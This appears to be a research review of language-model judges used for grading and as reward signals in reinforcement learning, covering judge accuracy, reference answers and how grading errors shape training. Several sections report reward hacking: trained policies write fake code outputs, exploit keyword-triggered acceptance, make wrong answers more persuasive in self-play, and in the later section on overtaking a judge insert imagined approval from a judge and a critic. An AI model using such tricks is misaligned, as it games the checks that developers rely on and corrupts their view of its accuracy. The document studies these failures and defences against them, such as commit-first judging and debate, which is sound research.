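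Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, also removed the need to solve the problem, by giving the judge a reference answer. They had models grade Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, and used Scott's pi, a chance-corrected statistic much like Cohen's kappa, to measure how well the verdicts agreed with those of a program that checks final answers. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. Qwen3-1.7B, about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with a reference.

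When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged answers to graduate and college-level science questions without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. The human graders in that part of the study marked answers by comparing them with the reference, so the standard favoured judges that did the same. A judge that correctly rejected a mistaken reference would have counted as wrong.

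When a judge can't work out the answer, it has to rely on something else. Stephan and colleagues studied pairs of answers in which one model was right and the other wrong. When the right answer came from the model that did better on the dataset overall, judges in some cases picked it almost every time. When it came from the weaker model, in many cases they picked it less than 20% of the time. A simple classifier could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from features of the writing, such as sequences of parts of speech. Favouring the stronger model's style does little harm to a ranking of models, since that model is usually right. It matters more when judging single answers, because it misleads the judge when the stronger model makes a mistake.

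### How the link changes with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues tested whether better solvers are better judges at every level of difficulty. They had 15 models each generate answers and judge them, using 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. The judges had no reference answers. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models, so it did not depend on any one judge.

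As problems got harder, judges accepted fewer of the right answers, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent trend. The simplified judge that solves and compares would behave in much the same way, because its true-positive rate equals its solve rate and its false-positive rate depends largely on coincidences. In case studies, the real judges often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging. When they rejected right answers on hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

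How often judges caught wrong answers depended mainly on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. The higher rate might partly reflect that Qwen3-32B is from the same model family as the judge, but nearly every judge accepted more wrong solutions as the models writing them improved. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while stronger ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A judge can catch a contradiction without knowing the answer, but it has to solve much of the problem itself to notice a missing case.

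Zhou and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Random guessing scores 50%. Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relationship was close to linear in mathematics and knowledge questions. Splitting the problems by difficulty showed three different patterns.

| Share of attempts that succeed | How judging changes as solving ability rises |
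|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | levels off near 65% in mathematics, flat elsewhere |
| 40–50% (medium) | rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | rises steadily, then steeply once the judge solves about 90% |

On hard reasoning questions, the judges did worse than guessing. As a filter for right answers, GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest and easiest problems, or on answers from strong models, and neither judge was much use in those cases. A developer who replaces a judge with a somewhat better solver can therefore expect the clearest benefit on problems of medium difficulty. These are mostly models from 2024 and early 2025, and problems that were hard for them may be routine now. But the comparison depends on how hard the problems are for the models, so a stronger judge might meet the same limit on harder problems.

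The difficulty scores came from an answer key, which a developer often won't have. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with an estimate of difficulty that needs no key and found the same trends. A developer could use such an estimate to decide which verdicts to send to an expert.

### Evidence that checking is easier

Two studies support the opposite intuition. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, lacked justification or depended on an earlier error. Only 4 of the 72 solutions by Claude were entirely correct.

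Each of the three models then labelled the steps in its own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model had written correctly with the share it labelled the same way as the mathematicians did. The share of matching labels was higher on all but a few problems. They conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

This sets a low bar for checking. If a solution has ten steps and six are sound, the model has written 60% of them correctly. A judge that accepts all ten steps is right about the six sound ones, so it also scores 60% without checking anything. To score higher, it only has to reject more flawed steps than sound ones. Claude, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 70.6% across all the solutions. Its published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of sound steps and 56% of flawed ones, so it could clear the bar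 while missing more than half of the errors.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges, whose ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard mathematics. This fits the claim that a model's ability to solve problems limits its ability to judge solutions. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps and 89.7% on whole solutions. GPT-4.1's averages imply that it accepted about 98% of sound steps and 86% of flawed ones. Gemini caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini making the same mistakes when judging as when solving may explain only part of its difficulty.

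Facts give clearer evidence, because a model either can recall a fact or can't. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. Tests during training measured whether each model could name the cure, and whether it could accept the right cure and reject a wrong one. All eight could check the facts earlier in training than they could produce them. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts declined faster than their ability to check them.

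The same gap appears in much larger models. GPT-5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, an average of 84%. That average isn't directly comparable with 50%, because a model that knew nothing could get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing but almost none of the scores. Youden's J, which corrects for guessing, is 0.80 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.68. If GPT-5.4 either recognizes a score or guesses, it can check about 68% of the games and recall 50%, an advantage of about 18 percentage points for checking, compared with 34 in the raw figures.

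A judge's reliability also depends on which wrong answers it sees. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a particular place in the American singles chart in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. When the researchers trained the open models on an updated version of an invented fact, the models switched to the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A judge trained on both an old dosage guideline and its replacement could accept answers based on either.

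More reasoning helped judges grade proofs but not check facts. On *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored 75 out of 100 at its highest reasoning effort and 61 at its lowest. Taking a majority vote over many quick gradings by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. More effort barely changed the overall accuracy of GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 on real-world facts, but it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Extra reasoning can help a judge work through a missing step in a proof, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned, such as a basketball score.

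### Two different comparisons

The studies on each side mostly measure different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Solving means | Judging means | Judging score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | giving a fully correct response | picking the right one of two | 50% |
| Sun and colleagues | giving the right answer | picking the right one of two | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | giving the right final answer | accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | 50% |
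| Pandit and colleagues | writing sound steps | labelling steps as experts do | equal to the share of sound steps |
| Davidson and colleagues | recalling a fact | accepting true statements and rejecting false ones | 50% |

The first three test whether a judge, or a group of judges, does better where it can solve more. The last two test whether a model's judging score is higher than its solving score. Both can be true of the same judge, as they were of GPT-4o in Krumdick and colleagues' study. On the questions it had failed to solve, its kappa without a reference was 0.30, which corresponds to picking the right response about 65% of the time if it never declared a tie. Recognizing a correct answer to these questions was therefore easier for it than producing one. But it judged them far less well than the questions it had solved, so failing to solve them still limited its judging.

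Comparing a judge's solving and judging scores does little to show whether a developer can trust it. A judge that picks the right response 65% of the time on problems it can't solve is better at judging than at solving, but it is still wrong 35% of the time. The developer needs the judge's error rates on the problems it can't solve, measured on answers from the models it will grade. These problems may well be the ones for which the developer most wants a judge.

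A judge might reliably solve the arithmetic in the bicarbonate question from the first section but fail the clinical part, and a single verdict on the whole answer would hide the difference. Splitting such questions into rubric criteria and testing the judge's knowledge of each would show where it needs a reference.

### What a reference answer needs

A reference answer can make up for most of what a judge doesn't know, but someone has to produce or verify it. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, financial professionals spent about an hour creating, cleaning and checking each question and its answer. A problem that no person or model has solved has no reference answer. References also help most when answers are short and easy to compare. On olympiad proofs, a marking scheme usually helped judges more than a reference solution.

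Some questions have several correct answers, and one reference will cover only some of them. Before testing their judges on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Chandak and colleagues removed questions that had more than one correct answer or were too vague without their multiple-choice options, which left fewer than half. For some tasks, matching an answer to a reference is also harder than checking the answer directly. If a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a judge can look for a loop. Comparing the answer with a reference network would be pointless, because a different network could be just as correct.

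Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, estimated how often references lead to wrong verdicts on factual questions. Two annotators fact-checked answers that an existing dataset had marked by comparison with lists of references, without seeing the references or the earlier marks. About 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Most of the errors therefore came from incomplete or outdated references that caused correct answers to be marked incorrect.

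Language-model judges that saw only the references repeated these errors. In an earlier sample, the researchers found 26 correct answers that the references had ruled out. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The researchers' grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it contains a serious factual error. Otherwise it consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. A model writes the note from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence what the search finds. On new answers, FactForm's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that had only references. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The approach works for facts that someone has written down and would help less with a new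 calculation.

Errors in references matter more as policies improve. Suppose 4% of the references are wrong, a judge follows them exactly, and the policy's errors are unrelated to those in the references. If the policy solves half of the problems, the judge wrongly rejects about 2% of its answers and correctly rejects about 50%. If the policy solves 98%, the judge wrongly rejects about 3.9% and correctly rejects about 2%, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. When a strong policy and a reference disagree, a developer should have an expert examine both before treating the answer as wrong.

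## How grading errors become training signal

A judge's agreement rate measures how often its verdicts match those of experts on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, each verdict also changes the policy, the model being trained. Two judges with the same agreement rate can push a policy in opposite directions, because the damage from a mistake depends on how the judge marked the other answers to the same question and on whether the policy can repeat whatever caused the mistake.

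### Eight answers to one question

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants. As in Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, the policy writes a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The size of each push depends on the answer's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

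Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two correct and six wrong, and the judge accepts both correct answers and three of the wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each accepted answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each rejected answer gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29. Because all five accepted answers get the same value, three-fifths of the positive training signal goes to wrong answers.

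The policy may still improve, because the three wrong answers that the judge caught are strongly penalized. The six wrong answers average −0.26, while each correct one gets +0.77. The table compares this lenient judge with a perfect one and with one that rejects both correct answers and accepts a single wrong one, as a judge might if it had made the same mistake itself.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Accepted / rejected answer gets | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers |
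|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Lenient | 62.5% | +0.77 / −1.29 | +0.77 | −0.26 |
| Mistaken | 62.5% | +2.65 / −0.38 | −0.38 | +0.13 |

The lenient and the mistaken judge each get three of the eight verdicts wrong, but only the lenient judge's verdicts train the policy to prefer correct answers. Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, an answer gets the largest positive advantage when it is the only one accepted. A judge that rarely accepts wrong answers can therefore still do harm if it accepts one and rejects the other seven answers. If the judge accepts all eight answers or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verdicts.

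A judge's accuracy on a fixed test partly predicts how well it works in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, replacing a rule-based mathematics checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

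### Random and systematic errors

A grading error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as a keyword or a style. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* because the model being trained can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but cannot control random ones.

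In the example, the lenient judge's three wrong acceptances are harmless in the long run if they are random. Next time, it will accept a different three, and a typical wrong answer will keep averaging −0.26. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the general rule. When errors are random, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

J / σ

where J is Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The lenient judge has a J of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and 0.5 / 0.484 ≈ 1.03, which is the difference between +0.77 and −0.26. In their model of training, the policy improves whenever J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. A low positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. They found the same turning point at zero when they trained a small model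 on programming tasks and flipped some of the test results at random.

Real training runs stop before random errors have fully averaged out. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of those experiments, policies trained with clean rewards scored 20.8. Policies trained with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. Tolerance for errors also varies by model. In another study they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

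Grading errors within a group also cancel out less than the group's size suggests, because they are correlated. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model write eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and graded them with rule-based programs. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight of them average out only as well as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent errors. This may be partly because a policy tends to write its final answer in the same form each time, so a program that misreads one answer misreads them all. Grading errors may also be more likely on every answer to a harder problem, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes. A model judge that misunderstands a question would presumably make correlated errors too.

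Egashira and colleagues show how much more damage a learnable error can do. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect checker to which they added one fault at a time. The table shows how often the trained models answered correctly.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
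| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords had different effects because they led the models to answer in different ways. A response that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, so accuracy rose and then stalled once nearly every response earned the reward. To use the word "python", the models wrote a program for the sum and, having no way to run it, made up the output. In one case they gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637. Training rewarded the made-up answers, and the models stopped doing arithmetic.

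The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the researchers limited the 10% tolerance to answers on one side of the correct one, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies ended up worse. A fault that harms one policy can also be harmless to another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never received the reward for doing so.

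The experimenters planted these faults, but model judges have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that used a judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### Which errors spread to new questions

A policy can also learn a mistake about one question without applying it to any other. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined this in 814 training runs. Policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions or replied "I don't know". They received a reward of 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

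One artificial grader accepted a wrong answer whenever the output of a scrambling function, applied to the question and answer, fell in a fixed 35% of its range. The grader always gave the same verdict on the same question and answer, but its errors had no pattern that a policy could apply to other questions. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions and 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the chance rate. The policy had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted for individual training questions.

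When a judge rejected correct answers to most questions of one type, the model trained on its grades also stopped answering new questions of that type. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, that were not in the training questions. Among the 750 training questions, it correctly answered twelve about other former states, but a strict judge, which accepted only answers it was almost certain of, rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it still knew most of the capitals.

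To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections at a more lenient setting and changed only those twelve by hand. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. An agreement rate would barely show the problem, since eleven mistakes in 750 would lower it by only about 1.5 percentage points. The problem wasn't visible in the overall training figures either, because policies trained by strict judges refused about as many questions they could answer as policies trained with random rejections at the same rate. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same answers.

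These results come from short factual questions. Yue and Vance also tried a task in which a model had to decide which requests to refuse, but the judge's wrong rejections didn't cluster in categories, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would spread. In expert work, a judge that marks down correct answers about a rare disease, for example, could train the policy to avoid the subject.

### The judge–truth gap

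During training a developer can always see the judge's pass rate, which is the share of answers it accepts, but usually not the policy's accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives how far apart they can be. The derivation starts from the same formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, written with the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects:

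pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

For the eight answers, this is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.375, which matches the difference between the pass rate of 62.5% and the accuracy of 25%. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, where it equals 1 − accuracy.

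A judge can overstate a policy's accuracy by at most the policy's error rate, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. A developer who expects accuracy to hold steady or rise during training can therefore use the current error rate to estimate the largest possible overstatement before training starts. That maximum is 10 percentage points for a policy that is right 90% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

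A small gap doesn't mean the judge is accurate, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can offset each other. DeepSeek-V3's errors partly offset each other in this way when it graded university proofs.

### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou measured the gap in self-play, in which one model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own judgments. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them without a reference answer. Direct preference optimization, a training method, then made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. A separate program checked the final answers against an answer key not used in training.

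On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during self-play, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The final gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.735, close to the maximum of about 0.8. Most of this gap existed before training, because the untrained model already accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, which produced a gap of 0.51. Self-play added about 0.23 by making the wrong answers more persuasive. They became shorter and tidier but still contained arithmetic mistakes.

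In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's scores and true accuracy barely changed, so the gap grew in the main experiment because training rewarded the judge's verdicts.

Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after self-play, although the policy had never trained against them.

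| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (judging itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Jury of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The jury accepted an answer only if all three judges did, yet it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three training runs, and 65% on average. It failed mainly because two of the judges each accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers after self-play. Even if the three had made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Zhou attributes the failure to a shared blind spot, because each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, but shared errors explain only part of it.

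When Zhou used the jury's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the jury accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used to compute the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

The set-up made exploitation unusually easy. Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning mode and made it reply in a fixed format, which held its accuracy near 20% on problems that the same model solved 93% of the time when working as a judge. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. In one of these tests, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-play, but few answers were wrong. On a set of factual questions with 89% accuracy, the judge slightly understated the model's performance. When Zhou repeated self-play with Gemma 3 12B as the policy, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise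 in the other two.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found a similar pattern when policies wrote out their reasoning. It used GRPO to train two small policies in twelve pairings of policy and judge. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, and in several it fell sharply. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's solutions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points. The smaller policy's gain under that reward could have been chance, so the judge may not be the only reason it failed to improve.

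The 7-billion-parameter judge in that study accepted one solution with a small addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's proposed repair is to have the judge write down its own final answer before it compares anything, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two match. A persuasive explanation then can't earn the reward by itself. Like the simplified judge in the previous section, this one accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so there is another limit:

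false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's solve rate

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems the policy got wrong, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers.

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when unsure was not enough. On 128 test problems, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, far above the 7% limit, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced its verdict. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, the rate fell to 1.2%. That is about one accepted wrong answer in a small sample, but when the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the policy's answer, it also accepted only about 1% of wrong answers, along with 97% of correct ones.

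The repair also worked when Zhou used it as the reward. In three self-play runs, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the better reward prevented the policy from exploiting the judge but did not improve its mathematics, at least in such short training.

Extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement, since in the Gemma runs the blind solver could write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and the ordinary judge only 256. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges that grade answers about images and found a smaller benefit. Telling the judges to answer the question before judging raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, while telling them to judge conservatively raised it by 25%. A developer should probably use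 a program to reject any answer that doesn't match the judge's own, since a judge can write down one answer and still accept a different one.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The school problems suited commit-first judging because the judge could solve nearly all of them. On a problem it can't solve, the judge behaves like the mistaken judge in the first table, which rejects the two correct answers and accepts only a wrong one that matches its own. If no answer matches, the judge rejects all eight and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

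When a judge grades by solving the problem and comparing answers, the previous section's formulas show that the training signal depends heavily on how often the judge and the policy make the same mistake. Suppose the judge solves a problem on 10% of tries, and its wrong answers match a given wrong answer from the policy 5% of the time. Then J is 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.055, and the policy learns very slowly. If the policy makes the judge's most common mistake and the match rate is 30%, J is 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.30 = −0.17, and training makes the policy worse on that problem. A correct solution that the judge would have missed earns the policy little reward in the first case and a penalty in the second.

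Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, tested this limit on multiple-choice questions. If a judge solves a share c of questions with k options, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other options, it accepts (1 − c) / (k − 1) of wrong answers. It can tell right from wrong only if c is above 1/k, the rate expected from guessing. On research mathematics questions with five options, Claude Sonnet solved 26.7%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The formula gives a maximum AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and the measured AUC was 0.49.

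Judges also decided which changes to keep in a set of written instructions for another model. A judge that could tell correct answers from incorrect ones on factual questions accepted no harmful changes, but its false-rejection rate was 44%. The final instructions were no better than those produced by accepting changes at random, though the comparison is rough because there were only three runs each. A judge that failed the test on mathematics accepted harmful changes at a rate of 50%.

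In Zhou's programming test, having a weak judge commit to its own solution before grading backfired. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and judges picked the program they rated highest. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, the gap between its acceptance rate and the share of picked programs that passed hidden tests was 0.59. Committing to a solution first raised the gap to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. For the larger Qwen3-8B, committing first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

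Other studies confirm Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a wrong reference, including the judge's own wrong answer, can make grading worse. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found the same pattern when judges used their own answers as references. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges deliberately false solutions to physics questions. The judges sometimes gave near-zero marks to correct answers that differed from the false solution.

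A developer can reduce the harm from grading errors by having the judge solve each problem several times and withholding reward when its answers disagree. This wouldn't catch a mistake the judge makes every time. The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, which most expert work lacks, and Zhou leaves longer answers to future research.

Even when the correct answer is a single number, a judge that solves the problem first can disregard information it needs from the answers it is grading. In the bicarbonate question, a judge might use the usual formula and settle on 780 mEq. It would then accept every answer that recommends 780 and reject one that recommends 150, however clearly that answer explains the danger of correcting the imbalance too fast. A judge that read the explanation before settling on a number might have recognized that 150 was right.

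## Training a policy that matches or passes its judge

A developer usually keeps the judge fixed while the policy trains, so a policy that keeps improving will catch up with its judge and may pass it. Training a policy with a judge it can match or pass could also become the normal way to build new models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The risk depends on what makes a judge exploitable, which researchers explain in two ways.

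### Two accounts of exploitation

According to the gap account, exploitation depends on the difference in ability between the policy and its judge. A policy that is better than its judge can make mistakes that the judge can't see. If this is right, even a judge that was adequate at the start becomes less safe each time the policy improves, so the developer has to keep upgrading it.

According to the judge-accuracy account, how easily a policy can exploit a judge depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. Even a weak policy can exploit an inaccurate judge, while an accurate judge is hard to exploit even for a strong policy. If so, a fixed judge should be about as hard to exploit after the policy passes it as before, and the developer should use the most accurate judge available.

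Results from earlier sections count against the simplest version of each account. In Zhou's self-play runs, one model both wrote and judged the answers, so the policy had no lead over its judge, yet the judge ended up accepting 91% of wrong answers. A fixed judge's accuracy can also depend on whose work it grades. Li's code judges accepted many more failed patches from the better agents than from the weaker ones. If a fixed judge makes more errors as the policy improves, both accounts predict growing exploitation. Researchers therefore have to compare different judges at similar gaps between policy and judge to tell the accounts apart.

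### A policy that overtakes its judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy that started slightly worse than its judge at mathematics and soon became better. The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge model itself solved 66.7% of the held-out problems.

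The judge read each question and the policy's visible solution, without a reference answer, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the policy's accuracy and the judge's discrimination, meaning how well its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

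MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. The MCC is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted 760 of 800 correct answers and 100 of 200 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.52.

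With the judge as the only source of reward, the policy learned some mathematics at first. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the judge's own accuracy. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The MCC declined steadily, so surpassing the judge doesn't seem to have been a turning point.

One problem shows the kind of wrong solution the judge was accepting late in training. A boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon, so if k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9. Adding these up over all the subsets of letters 1 to 7 gives 704.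 The policy assumed that letter 9 would come next and counted only the subsets that might remain, which gave 2⁷ = 128. It filled the rest of its solution with imagined remarks in which a judge and an opponent approved of the logic. The real judge repeated the policy's argument and accepted 128.

Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of the policy's solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A policy doesn't need to be better at mathematics than its judge to use any of these tricks, so they fit the gap account poorly.

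The tricks also carried over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a policy that learned from the answer key did much worse on held-out problems than on its training problems, but the gap was smaller for a policy that learned from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

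Two simpler attempts to help the judge failed. Rewarding whichever of two solutions the judge preferred led the policy to exploit the judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Making the policy write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the policy later exploited the judge more severely.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues had more success with debate, in which a critic argues against each solution before the judge votes. One model plays both the solver and the critic, with different prompts. A round goes as follows:

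1. The solver reasons privately and then writes a visible solution.
2. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons privately and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A critic that exceeds the word limit loses some reward.

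About half of each training batch improves the model as a solver, and the other half improves it as a critic, whose purpose is to make the reward more accurate. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would keep only the solver's first response after training.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
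| Judge alone | 72.6% | falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | holds steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | levels off |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on true answers: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the steadiness. For expert work they are surely right, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

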